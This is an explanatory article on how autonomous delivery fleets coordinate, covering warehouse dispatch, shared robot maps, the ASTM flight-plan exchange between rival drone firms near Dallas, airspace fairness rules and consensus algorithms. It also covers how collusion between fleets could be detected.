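# Whether autonomous delivery fleets can coordinate without central control, and how such coordination could be detected

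## How delivery fleets are controlled and what their vehicles share

An autonomous delivery fleet is a group of vehicles that carry goods and do most of their own driving or flying. Sidewalk robots about the size of a picnic cooler bring meals and groceries over a mile or two. Drones fly light parcels to houses, driverless vans work on public roads, and wheeled robots move shelves and packages inside warehouses. All of them depend on outside information, such as an order, a map or the position of the vehicle in front, and much of it comes from other vehicles. This exchange raises the questions of whether a fleet, or several rival fleets, can come to act as a group without any person or program directing the whole, and how an outsider could tell.

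Both questions depend on who decides what in an ordinary fleet. In most commercial fleets of late 2026, central software assigns deliveries, and each vehicle controls at least part of its own trip.

### The fleets of late 2026

Amazon has by far the largest fleet, nearly all of it indoors. It announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, with robots in more than 300 facilities. In October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still gave the total as more than one million.

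Most companies that publish figures have outdoor fleets numbering in the thousands, though some fleets are much smaller. Starship Technologies (2026), an Estonian maker of six-wheeled sidewalk robots, counted more than 3,000 of them in June, at over 300 locations in eight countries. According to the Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*, the company had 127 robots in 2018 and 2,414 in 2025, when they covered 5.2 million kilometres, or roughly six kilometres per robot per day.

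Musa (2026) reported in *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* that Coco Robotics, a Californian rival, had built more than 1,000 robots by November 2026. In February the company had expected thousands to be in service by the end of the year. Serve Robotics entered its seventh and eighth large American markets, Washington and San Jose, in the summer, according to *Serve Launches Robot Delivery with Wonder* (2026). The South Korean company Woowa Brothers runs a much smaller fleet of a little over 20 robots from a single shop in Seoul.

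Drones are spreading too. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* mentions a new drone that the food platform DoorDash has built for northern California, and Texans' complaints about the noise of Amazon's drones. Coco's newest pavement robot can also use bike lanes and streets where the law allows.

### Who decides what

Dispatch is the choice of which vehicle carries which order. For sidewalk robots, a food platform often makes much of that choice. Coco Robotics (2026) said at its Washington launch that customers who order through partners such as DoorDash may be matched with a robot at checkout, a step in which the robot has no role. DoorDash also supplies orders to Serve in Washington and San Jose, and Coco operates in both cities. Robots from the two competing companies can arrive at the same restaurants at the same hour because one platform sent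 them both.

People decide where the robots start the day. In Britain, Coco has hired a repair company, Tyred, whose staff take the robots out to their zones each morning, swap batteries, rescue the ones that get stuck and bring them back at night. Tyred's co-founder told Musa that robots "work to meal peaks", so the company positions its field staff for lunch and dinner. An observer who saw robots gather at noon would be seeing the effect of demand for lunch.

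Delivery vehicles increasingly handle both route planning (choosing streets) and driving (steering and braking) on board. Coco Robotics announced in February 2026 that its second-generation robot does both on an onboard computer, without relying on a cloud connection. Starship's robots also keep going if they lose their link to the data centre. Coco still influences its robots' routes from outside, however. As Jones (2026) described in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, the company tracks congestion in real time through the robots' sensors and human workers, and the robots favour the routes with the least traffic.

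Remote assistance covers the rest, with staff at a distance responding to a vehicle's requests for guidance or steering it when it is stuck. Some of the most detailed recent figures come from Woowa Brothers, which operates the food platform Baemin. These are the company's own operating figures, not the results of an outside study. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) presents the main figure as a share of journeys, but it is a share of distance travelled. The fleet drives about 7,000 kilometres a month, so the remaining 0.8 per cent is some 56 kilometres. That could mean a few metres of help at an awkward kerb on every trip, or a small number of trips that staff steered from end to end.

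Interventions per delivery in Seoul fell to about an eighth of their initial level, and Starship reports a fall of the same size per kilometre. Baemin operators used to watch every robot continuously, and each could oversee only two or three. One operator can now oversee more than 20, because the monitoring system assigns a person a specific task when a robot needs help. One person could therefore look after the entire Seoul fleet. If that person advised one robot after another to avoid a certain street, someone watching from the pavement would see what looked like an agreement among the robots.

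### Amazon's warehouses and the case for a central dispatcher

Under central control, one system decides what every vehicle in the fleet does. Few fleets strictly meet that definition, since nearly every modern robot makes some decisions about its own movement. Amazon's warehouses are the clearest large example of central control over tasks, and their design goes back to Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012.

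*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2007) describes the Kiva system, in which robots slide under movable shelves, lift them and carry them to workers, who pick out the items. A program called the Job Manager receives all customer orders and assigns robots, shelves and workstations to them. Each robot has its own software agent, which plans the robot's path with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

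When the Job Manager assigns a robot to bring a shelf to a station, it instructs the station to request the shelf. The station has no data on the shelf's location and passes the request to the robot's agent. The agent looks up the location, plans a path, fetches the shelf and turns the required side towards the worker. When the station releases the shelf, the agent requests a place to store it. No step requires robots to negotiate with each other. Wurman and colleagues call the robots "essentially independent" because none relies on another to finish its own task.

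The argument for assigning tasks centrally is that the savings come from comparing options across the whole warehouse. Picking three items from one shelf costs less than picking them from three, so the Job Manager looks for orders that have products in common and sends them to the same station. No single robot has the information to do this. Central assignment is also easier because one company owns the building, the robots and the orders, and the floor is a known, closed space. Outdoor surroundings are far less orderly, but the same argument applies to dispatch because the platform has the list of waiting customers, which a robot on the pavement lacks.

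A central dispatcher does not find the best possible plan. Kiva used rules of thumb that compared the estimated cost of the available choices at each moment. Wurman and colleagues rejected global optimisation as impractical because orders arrive all day and priorities change with the lorry timetable, so decisions cannot wait for a long calculation. The problem may also involve tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins, the best answer depends on how the robots get in each other's way, and human workers take unpredictable amounts of time.

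Symbotic, another maker of warehouse robots, describes the same limit in its system. Its central software replans roughly every five seconds on hundreds of processor cores. Finding the optimal paths for many robots at once is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical amount of time.

Amazon has kept the basic division of labour. It says that Hercules, one of its shelf-carrying robots, makes key decisions about its own movement but takes overall direction from central planning software. Amazon has also described sorting centres where robots carrying single packages decide even less for themselves, because computers in the cloud plan each robot's path along virtual streets that fix the direction of travel.

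Even so, the dispatcher does not determine everything the fleet does as a group. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), a paper on predicting robot traffic, describes fleets that receive their tasks from "a centralized coordinator" but still produce congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves. These are emergent behaviours, which are patterns in the group that no single vehicle's instructions describe. A traffic jam, for example, forms when one robot waits for another and a third waits behind both.

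The paper compares four learned models that forecast where robots will go over the next 60 seconds, and tests them on a week of data from seven warehouse floors. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

(actual travel time − travel time with no interference) ÷ actual travel time

The model that forecast the delay most accurately predicted each robot's next action using only that robot's recent history, the 30 nearest robots and nearby objects. Its forecast was off by 3.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for a much larger model that also used data from the whole floor. The models differed in size and training data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that jams build up from interactions between neighbouring robots and can be predicted from local data, even where a central system has set every destination. A group pattern such as a jam is therefore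 poor evidence that a fleet lacks a dispatcher.

Amazon uses these forecasts to control its robots. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots in full, faster than real time, would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available time to optimise its plans. A learned model gives a quick estimate instead. Amazon says DeepFleet has made travel 10 per cent more efficient by assigning tasks better and routing robots around likely congestion.

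One argument against so much centralisation comes from *Mixed Modes of Autonomy for Scalable Communication and Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (Bird, 2011), which simulated robots in an open-pit mine, a container port and a warehouse. It compared central control, robots that coordinated by messages, robots that did not communicate, and a mixture in which robots coordinated among themselves under a central controller's oversight. With large numbers of robots, the mixture generally kept more of them usefully at work than the other schemes did, and it used much less radio capacity. Its performance also declined gradually when communication failed, whereas a purely central scheme depends on one controller. These simulations are 15 years old, but commercial design is moving in the same direction. Amazon is testing a new version of Proteus, a robot that moves carts among employees. In FreightWaves'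 *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*, the head of Amazon Robotics says that, when given a task, the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Amazon expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

### What the vehicles share

The most basic data shared within a fleet are positions and destinations. DeepFleet's record for each warehouse robot includes its position, the direction it faces, its destination and whether it carries a load. Some fleets also share plans for where a vehicle will be later. Rival drone operators near Dallas exchange such plans so that their flights do not cross.

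Outdoor robots share maps of obstacles. When Coco enters a new city, its robots spend about a week driving around to record pavements, ramps, poles and narrow passages, and they keep updating the map as they work. Carl Hansen, a vice-president at Coco, told the Washington radio station WTOP that when a robot meets a fallen branch or a toppled scooter, it takes another route and the obstruction goes onto the map, "so the next Coco won't hit the same obstruction". In Seoul, Woowa Brothers has a similar system that updates navigation maps with construction work and road conditions its robots record during deliveries.

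The second Coco robot changes its route because of something only the first one detected. Neither robot sends the other a message, and no dispatcher needs to order the detour. The company maintains the shared map, but the newer robots plan their routes on board, so the information is held centrally while at least part of the decision is made locally. A false entry would spread as easily as a true one, so much depends on details such as how long an entry stays on the map and whether a second robot has to confirm it.

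Coco also shares its hazard data in real time with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind and partially sighted people, which gives its users spoken warnings. An observation by a Coco robot can therefore change the path of a pedestrian who has no connection with the company, and a rival's robot could technically use such data too.

Shared training data affect a fleet more slowly. Robots record their trips, engineers use the recordings to train the next version of the driving software, and the whole fleet then runs it. The chief executives of Coco and Serve have each said in almost the same words that every trip makes "the whole fleet smarter". Pooled training also makes the robots more alike. If the new software mistakes wet paving for deep water, every robot will make the same mistake at the same kind of spot, even if the robots exchange no messages that day. Some of this similarity may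 extend across companies, since Coco and its competitor Cartken build on the same Nvidia computing platform, though shared hardware makes robots much less alike than shared driving software does.

### Three arrangements and three kinds of channel

Delivery vehicles can be coordinated in three basic ways. Under central control, one system decides for all of them. In a federated system, separate organisations run their own systems and exchange data under common rules, as the drone operators near Dallas do. Under decentralised coordination, vehicles adjust to one another using information they exchange or observe, and no system decides for all of them. Real fleets mix the three. A Coco robot receives its order from a central platform, navigates with an on-board computer and avoids a scooter that another robot found. Calling the whole fleet "centralised" or "decentralised" would hide these differences,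 so it is better to classify each decision separately.

Vehicles can adjust to one another only through a channel, meaning any route by which one vehicle's state can affect another's action. The most obvious channel is a message from one vehicle to another. A shared database is less direct, since one vehicle can write to it and another can read from it later without the two ever being in contact.

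In the remaining kind, vehicles affect one another by changing their surroundings. A robot that breaks down on a narrow pavement forces the next one into a detour, and wheel tracks through fresh snow make one path easier than the others. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy in 1959 for this kind of coordination among termites, where the mud one insect deposits prompts others to add more in the same place. Traffic in Amazon's warehouses is somewhat similar, because a robot standing in an aisle changes what its neighbours can do.

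The evidence an investigator can find depends on the kind of channel. Messages leave traces in the vehicles' logs or on the radio network, and a database's owner can keep a history of who wrote what. A change in the surroundings may leave no digital record, and it still carries information when every radio is off.

### Ten robots that avoid the same street

Suppose ten sidewalk robots normally use Mill Street, and one Tuesday none of them does. A resident would see the ten robots acting as a group, which could have at least four causes.

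In the simplest case, a dispatcher directs the fleet. A staff member draws a box around Mill Street on a screen, and the central system sends all ten robots another way. Similarly, when an electrician needed to bring a large lifting platform into a Kiva warehouse, staff blocked off the area in software, and the system routed every robot around that area. In both cases, the robots behave alike because they follow the same instruction.

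Even without a dispatcher, all ten robots would turn back from a trench across the street, because each would detect it with its own cameras. The trench is a common cause, meaning an outside event or shared software that makes vehicles act alike although none responds to another. The resident could easily see a trench from the window, but not faulty software that classifies the street's new red paving as a barrier. In that case, the robots would appear to turn back for no reason.

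Coordination requires one robot's behaviour to depend on another's. Suppose one of ten robots finds a scooter across the pavement at noon and enters it on the shared map. The other nine change course because of that report, without having come near the scooter. The effect can also outlast its cause. If someone picks the scooter up at ten past twelve, but the map keeps the entry until a passing robot clears it, the fleet may avoid the street all afternoon because no robot passes to clear the entry, even though nobody programmed the fleet to stay away.

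Collusion also involves competing interests. Suppose five of the robots belong to one company and five to its rival. Mill Street is steep and slow, and deliveries there lose money, but a company that served it would win customers elsewhere in the district and force the other to follow. Both would then earn less. If each company stays away on condition that the other does, the two are colluding at the expense of the people who live there. They may have agreed to this explicitly, or they may have arrived at it by watching each other's robots. The second case is tacit collusion, in which competitors reach a jointly profitable outcome without an explicit agreement. If each company would have avoided the street whatever its rival did, they are not colluding, and the hill is only a common cause of their decisions.

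Counting how often the robots choose the same route will not separate these cases, because the routes match in all of them. The statistical measures of dependence used on groups of AI agents have the same problem. Timing helps somewhat, because robots that meet a trench turn back one by one at its edge, while robots that read a map turn off several streets earlier. However, robots under a dispatcher's orders also turn off early. An intervention test gives a firmer answer. An investigator deliberately changes one vehicle or cuts one channel and observes whether the others respond. If one robot loses access to the shared map and drives up to the scooter before it turns, it was relying on the map. If it still turns off early, the investigator has to look for another channel or a dispatcher. For the two companies, the equivalent test is to have one serve Mill Street again for a few weeks, with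 costs and demand unchanged, and see whether the other company's robots also return.

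## Rival delivery drones sharing airspace near Dallas

In the northern and eastern suburbs of Dallas, two competing companies coordinate their drone flights every day without a central controller. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, delivers for Walmart, and Flytrex delivers restaurant meals. Since May 2025 their computers have exchanged flight plans automatically, and each company changes its own plan if it conflicts with one the other has already registered. This coordination is unusually easy to examine because a published standard specifies what data the companies exchange and when.

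The arrangement grew out of a trial under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and a third company, Zipline, to deliver packages in the same airspace, the first such permission in the United States. The companies organise the traffic themselves under the agency's oversight, and all flights stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft. Wing also demonstrated the method that year with the Irish company Manna and ANRA Technologies, which makes traffic software. In May 2025 Wing (2025) announced that it and Flytrex were using the method in daily operations. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the FAA's Part 108 rule, which would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, went to regulatory review in July 2026 and has a legal deadline of 7 December.

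Every participating fleet needs a traffic service, a program that exchanges its flight plans with other companies' programs. Commercial UAV News' *A Closer Look at the Dallas Fort Worth UTM Key Site* lists Wing, Zipline and DroneUp as companies with their own traffic services, while Manna uses ANRA's. A company's software can therefore plan its whole fleet centrally, while the traffic services coordinate with each other without a central controller.

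### From declaration to take-off

The protocol is the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. For each flight, a company declares an operational intent, made up of one or more blocks of airspace. Each block starts at the earliest time the drone could enter it and ends at the latest time it could leave. The blocks include margins for wind, navigation errors and late departures. A company with precise drones can declare smaller blocks, and its rivals don't need to know how those drones fly.

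Two operational intents conflict when a block from one and a block from the other share at least one point in space and their times overlap. The times overlap if:

later of the two start times < earlier of the two end times

Suppose a Wing drone and a Flytrex drone will cross above the same road junction at the same height shortly after noon. Wing registers its plan at 12:00, and Flytrex starts planning a minute later.

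| | Wing | Flytrex, first draft | Flytrex, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 12:03:00 | 12:04:00 | 12:04:30 |
| Block over the junction starts | 12:05:10 | 12:05:40 | 12:06:10 |
| Drone expected at the junction | 12:05:35 | 12:06:05 | 12:06:35 |
| Block over the junction ends | 12:06:00 | 12:06:30 | 12:07:00 |

In Flytrex's first draft, the two blocks overlap for 20 seconds, from 12:05:40 to 12:06:00. The drones would pass the junction 30 seconds apart, which is 600 metres at 20 metres per second. ASTM defines a conflict as an overlap between two declarations, so the drones in a conflict might never have come close to each other.

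To find the overlap, Flytrex's traffic service first sends the area and time of its flight to the discovery and synchronisation service. This shared register holds only a reference to each flight plan, with the plan's approximate location and the address of the traffic service that manages it. The register returns references to all overlapping plans and, because it divides the map into coarse grid cells, sometimes to plans that are only nearby. Here it returns the reference to Wing's flight. Flytrex's service then contacts Wing's directly, downloads the exact blocks and compares them with its own.

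One of the flights now has to change. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), a checklist agency staff use to assess traffic services, treats conflicts between plans as prohibited. Where a regulator forbids conflicts between flights of equal priority, ASTM's rule favours the flight with the earlier plan, so Wing's drone keeps its route and Flytrex has to plan around it.

ASTM leaves the method open so that companies can develop their own. Flytrex could choose another height, fly around the junction or wait. In this example, it delays take-off by 30 seconds, so its block over the junction starts ten seconds after Wing's ends. If Flytrex found no conflict-free route, it could not fly as planned.

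Flytrex's service submits the revised plan to the register with the version number of Wing's plan. This number changes whenever Wing changes the plan. If Wing postponed its flight by half a minute while Flytrex's service was still calculating, Flytrex would submit an outdated number. The register would then refuse Flytrex's plan and return a list of the plans Flytrex needed to check again. Without this step, Flytrex could fly a route based on Wing's old plan and collide with Wing's drone.

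The plan's status becomes "Accepted" when the register takes it, "Activated" when Flytrex is about to fly, and "Ended" after the flight, when Flytrex's service deletes the plan. While the flight is active, the service must keep track of new or changed plans nearby.

The version number shows that Flytrex's service had the current version of Wing's plan, but not that Flytrex avoided Wing's flight. Each company's own program is responsible for avoiding the other's flights. The register could not check whether it did, since it neither stores nor processes flight details, according to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*. InterUSS is an open-source project that wrote the register's software and tests for the services that use it. In one of these tests, the register refuses a plan that overlaps two others when a version number is missing, and accepts it once both numbers are present.

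### One register with several hosts

Several organisations can each run a copy of the register that can refuse flight plans, although it looks rather like a central controller. Its structure caused enough confusion that a NASA engineer wrote a short guide to the terminology. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) explains that each copy has at least two database servers, and that all the servers work together as one logical database. A company can read from or write to any copy with the same result, and can switch to another copy if one fails.

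The version check depends on both companies using one logical database. If Wing and Flytrex used separate registers and filed at the same moment, each might find the airspace empty, and both plans could go through. Rios compares two connected registers to prisoners in different cells who play chess by calling out their moves, each with a separate board. They can play this way, but mistakes are likely. With a single database, one plan comes first and the other company has to take account of it.

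The companies and agencies involved wanted a hosting arrangement that would keep the service running if one host failed and wouldn't require them to "pick a winner" to run it. Competitors have good reason to care who runs the service, because a company that ran the only register could, in principle, delay a rival's plans or study the pattern of its filings.

No system chooses routes, heights or departure times for both companies. The companies do share some things, including the list of flight plans, the rule about who goes first and the condition for registering a flight. People also agreed together on the terms of membership. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* describes a shared governance and data agreement that began with five companies and grew to more than 12 in less than a year.

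Unmanned Airspace describes the data sharing as bottom-up, decentralised and supervised by the regulator. ASTM's term for drone traffic management, "a federated set of services", fits better because the drones do not work out an order among themselves as they fly.

These common parts also expose both fleets to the same failures. If every copy of the register stopped taking plans, new flights would stop in both fleets, much as they would under a central dispatcher. A failure at one company might also hold up the other. Under ASTM's procedure for such a failure, a traffic service that does not respond gets the status "down" and its accepted flights drop to the lowest priority. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) listed the handling of unavailable services among the gaps that still needed work. According to the 2024 checklist, no service in the American scheme will receive the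 "down" status.

If Wing's server then stopped responding, Flytrex could not get the version number of a Wing flight in its path, and the register would reject Flytrex's plan. That is the safe outcome, but it means that one company's computer fault can ground a competitor's drones. InterUSS's published results list the cases that simulate a failed traffic service as "Not tested".

Through the exchange, competitors also learn something about each other's business. The last block of a delivery flight lies over or near the customer's home, and a traffic service can subscribe to notices about an area where it has no flights. A company that kept these notices could build a partial map of where and when its rival delivers. The data agreement is meant to govern such use, but the protocol's design does not prevent it.

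### Two months over Little Elm and Wylie

The fullest performance figures come from a Flytrex press release carried by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). Flytrex reported that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. In Wylie, a Wing site is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

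Flytrex and Wing flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day, and their combined daily flights rose by 215 per cent from January to February. Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, attributed these results to Flytrex and added no independent count. The press release's headline gives a larger figure of nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators, which the two-month total does not explain.

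The absence of conflicts is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Flytrex uses the word as ASTM does, a conflict is an overlap between two plans, and the system is meant to block such plans. Zero conflicts would then mean that the software worked as intended, but counting near misses would require data on where the drones actually flew.

A more useful figure, which the press release doesn't give, would be the number of flights that had to change because of a rival's plan. If 500 of the 8,000 had moved by half a minute or taken another route, the two fleets would have been responding to each other. If none had, the drones would have flown the same way with the connection switched off.

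Traffic was light enough that changes may have been rare. Eight thousand flights over 31 active days is about 260 a day, or six or seven an hour for each company in each of the two suburbs over a ten-hour day. Even in February, after the increase, the rate was probably around ten an hour. The results show that two competitors can run the protocol every day without people negotiating individual flights, which is a real achievement, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work in crowded airspace.

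### Collisions that advance planning can and cannot prevent

ASTM estimates that comparing plans before take-off makes a mid-air collision roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate comes from a safety analysis with stated assumptions, not from accident records. It depends most on how often drones depart from their plans and how many of the aircraft in the area take part.

A simple calculation shows why participation has such a large effect. The system can separate two drones only if both have declared their plans. Suppose drones meet at random and a share *p* of them take part. The share of meetings that the system covers is then:

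*p* × *p* = *p*²

If 90 per cent of drones take part, both drones are participants in 81 per cent of meetings. Even if coordination prevented every collision in those meetings, it would reduce collisions overall by a factor of only about five. A hundredfold reduction across all drones would require at least 99.5 per cent to take part. The 100- to 1,000-fold reduction therefore does not apply to a suburb where hobbyists also fly.

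The standard does not cover non-participating drones. It covers crewed aircraft only when an authorised body enters their flight area as a constraint, so a helicopter that arrives without such an entry will not appear in the system. The standard also assumes that, apart from short gaps, the operator stays connected to both the drone and the traffic service.

The protocol also doesn't cover last-minute avoidance. It compares flight plans, while avoidance in flight depends on current positions and speeds. If a gust pushes a drone out of its block or a helicopter comes over the trees, some other system has to prevent a collision. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson disagree about the balance between planned separation and dynamic separation in flight.

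### How outsiders can check the system

To pass the FAA's review, a traffic service must produce a report from an accepted set of automated tests. In InterUSS's tests, a mock traffic service stands in for the rival company. The mock service registers a flight, and the service being tested then tries to plan another flight through the same airspace. A service that coordinates properly will not proceed with the conflicting plan. In another scenario, the mock service supplies invalid flight data, and the service being tested should fail to plan its flight.

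This is an intervention test, and it gives much clearer evidence than watching the sky over Wylie. Two drones that never meet may be coordinating, or they may just have plenty of room. The test changes only the mock flight, so a change in the other service's plan must be a response to it.

Passing the test shows that a program can coordinate, but an investigator needs records to learn whether it did so on a particular afternoon. Under the FAA's checklist, traffic services should keep all their data for at least 45 days and supply them to the agency within three business days of a request. Timestamps should use a common time standard, and logs should allow investigators to reconstruct an event. With both companies' logs, the FAA could see when Flytrex downloaded Wing's plan and what Flytrex registered afterwards. Residents and local newspapers don't have this access, and the data may be deleted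 after 45 days.

Another check, which ASTM calls aggregate conformance monitoring, tests whether drones fly where their operators said they would. After each flight, the traffic service reviews the operator's recent flights over a set number of days or flight hours, whichever includes more flights. It calculates whether the drones stayed inside their blocks for the required share of the time and left them rarely enough. If not, the operator receives a notice with the period and the results. Persistent failures may mean that the blocks are too small, that the operator has overestimated its drones' precision, or that its procedures are poor.

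The check is better at finding blocks of airspace that are too small than ones that are too large. A company that declared twice the airspace it needed would have an excellent record, while its rivals would have to fly around the unused space. ASTM intends blocks to be as small as safety allows, and the FAA asks each service to explain how it chose their size. Detecting oversized blocks would still require comparing them with actual flight tracks.

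Aggregate monitoring also comes too late to help while a drone is off course. ASTM has a separate live service for this. When a drone leaves its block, its traffic service adds new blocks that cover where it may go and notifies the services that manage nearby flights, which can request its position. In its October 2024 checklist, the FAA marked the related requirement as not applicable because the scheme did not include live monitoring. Under those terms, a stray Flytrex drone would count against Flytrex's record afterwards, but the protocol would not warn Wing during the flight.

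### Whether it pays to file first

ASTM does not require fair access to airspace, but it does require services to log information that could inform a later rule. Because the earlier plan has priority, each company has a reason to file as soon as it can. A company that registered a flight when the customer ordered would have priority over one that waited until the food was ready. An observer would then see one company's drones regularly waiting for its competitor's, even though neither company had agreed to give way to the other.

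Evans, Egorov and Munn (2020), then at Airbus, simulated a very similar situation in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*. Two delivery companies served the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. One always filed its flight plans at the moment it wanted to depart, while the other filed up to 30 minutes ahead. Whichever filed later had to delay its take-off until its path was clear.

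When each company flew 25 flights an hour, filing early made almost no practical difference, because average delays never exceeded nine seconds. Still, by filing 7.5 minutes ahead, the early company cut its delays to about what they would have been with no competitor in the air. At 100 flights an hour, it had to file about 15 minutes ahead to get the same result.

At 250 flights an hour, a company that filed early shifted much of the delay to its competitor. When one company filed 30 minutes ahead, its average delay was just over 30 minutes, while the other's was more than 105 minutes. A company alone in the same airspace would have waited about six minutes.

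Evans and colleagues also calculated a fairness score. For two companies with costs *P*₁ and *P*₂, it is the geometric mean of the costs divided by their ordinary mean:

*E* = √(*P*₁ × *P*₂) ÷ ((*P*₁ + *P*₂) ÷ 2)

The score is 1 when both bear the same cost and approaches 0 when one bears nearly all of it. It depends heavily on how delay translates into cost. If cost equals delay, waits of 30 and 105 minutes give a score of about 0.83. If cost rises with the square of the delay, on the view that long waits are disproportionately harmful, the same waits give about 0.53. Evans and colleagues used roughly the second approach for delays over five minutes and reported a score below 0.6. Choosing between the two requires a judgement about what customers and companies can tolerate, which the simulation cannot provide.

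The most extreme simulated delays probably overstate real ones. The simulated drones could only wait, whereas real drones can also change route or height. Also, 250 departures an hour from one warehouse means one every 14 seconds, and the researchers attribute much of the delay to crowding there. In each suburb, Wing and Flytrex each made fewer than half as many flights per hour as in the simulation's lightest case. At current traffic levels, a head start near Dallas probably saves a few seconds per flight.

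A second simulation found a different advantage, in the number of flights approved. *Scalable U-Space Authorization Workflow enabling Fairness and Capacity Management* (Carramiñana, Besada and colleagues, 2024) modelled 32 operators under the European rules, which require first come, first served among ordinary flights. Half the operators filed 14 to 24 hours before take-off and half filed 4 to 14 hours before. Flights that conflicted with earlier plans did not receive approval. In the median run, the early group had 1.47 times as many flights approved as the late group. These lead times suit planned inspections much better than hot meal deliveries, but the result shows that the advantage does not depend on the particular delays in the Airbus model.

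Evans and colleagues suggest limiting how early a plan can gain priority. All ordinary flights would have equal standing until a fixed time before departure, after which the earlier plan would take priority. With a limit of 250 seconds, the fairness score in their simulations never fell below 0.95. A company could still file half an hour ahead, but filing that early would give it no advantage. Another rule would have to settle conflicts before the limit.

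Carramiñana and colleagues tested a quota instead. Each operator could place a limited number of simultaneous flights in a high-priority queue, and the rest went into a lower-priority one. The final decision came closer to take-off. The scheme reduced the early group's advantage from 1.47 to 1.25 with little effect on the total number of approved flights. It also helped small operators, whose approval rate rose to 1.23 times that of large ones. Under first come, first served, small and large operators had similar approval rates, but the large operators took most of the airspace because they filed four times as many plans.

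Any such rule can also change what companies disclose. Evans and colleagues recall that American airports once allocated landing slots by estimated arrival time, so airlines stopped reporting delays and cancellations to the FAA. Reporting improved after a reform let airlines keep the slots and use them for other flights. Under first-planned priority, a drone company is instead tempted to over-report by registering flights for orders it only expects. In the register, these flights look the same as real deliveries, although the logs would show a high rate of cancelled plans.

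No rule for allocating airspace is neutral. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, point out that first come, first served seems fair to some because everyone has the same chance to be first, but unfair to others because some businesses cannot plan ahead. An auction treats all bids alike but favours companies with more money. A regulator could also try to make the worst-off operator as well off as possible, which might increase total delay. They conclude that the regulator has to decide which kind of fairness to pursue.

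## Robots that divide deliveries by exchanging bids

Near Dallas, each drone company decides which of its own drones flies an order and checks a shared register to see where rivals have already filed plans. Robots can also divide orders among themselves without a dispatcher or register. Each robot exchanges messages with the robots in range, and they use a consensus algorithm to agree on which robot takes which parcel. Such an algorithm is a rule that lets machines reach agreement on a value or plan by communicating only with their neighbours. Commercial fleets mostly use central software to assign parcels, so the evidence for this method comes from proofs, simulations and a few laboratory robots.

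### Agreeing on an average

The simplest consensus algorithm makes a group agree on a number. Suppose three robots have 3, 6 and 12 parcels waiting and need to work out an equal share. In each round, every robot moves its number a fraction ε towards each neighbour's number:

new value = old value + ε × (sum over neighbours of: neighbour's value − old value)

The robots A, B and C stand in a line, so A and C can each reach B but not each other. With ε set to one third, their numbers change like this:

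| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 7 | 8.33 |
| 10 | 6.92 | 7 | 7.08 |

In the first round, A's number is 3 below B's and C's is 6 above it, so B's number rises by a third of the difference between those gaps, which is 1. The total stays at 21 in every round because each exchange raises one robot's number by as much as it lowers its neighbour's. The three numbers therefore converge on their average, 7, even though A never receives a message from C.

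Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out when this works. The network must be connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two robots, and the fraction ε must be smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has. B has two neighbours, so any ε below one half works. Two robots using an ε of 1 would swap numbers for ever. If some links carry messages in only one direction, every robot must still be able to get messages to every other, directly or through other robots. The group will then agree, but it will agree on the plain average only if the total weight of each robot's incoming links equals that of its outgoing ones.

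How quickly the robots agree depends on which of them are linked. Each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by at most 1 − ελ₂, where λ₂ is the network's algebraic connectivity, a number calculated from the map of these links. For three robots in a line, λ₂ is 1, which gives the factor of two thirds in the table from round 1 onwards.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues compare two networks of 20 robots. In a ring where each robot reaches its four nearest neighbours, the algebraic connectivity λ₂ is 0.48. In a random scatter where robots reach everything within a fixed range, λ₂ is 0.25. The busiest robot in the scatter has eight neighbours, so the step size ε must be smaller. Disagreement halves within about 7 rounds in the ring, with ε at 0.2, and within about 27 rounds in the scatter, with ε at 0.1. A few long-distance links can greatly increase λ₂. In a network of 1,000 robots with ten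 neighbours each, rewiring links at random can make λ₂ more than 1,500 times as large as in a regular network.

### From averages to bids

Robots can settle who collects a parcel by agreeing on a maximum rather than an average, since two robots cannot each take half of it. In this close relative of the averaging rule, each robot keeps the highest number it has received and passes it on, until the whole connected group has the same maximum. Olfati-Saber and Murray analysed this as max-consensus in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*. If the numbers are bids with the bidders' names attached, the robots can hold an auction without a central auctioneer.

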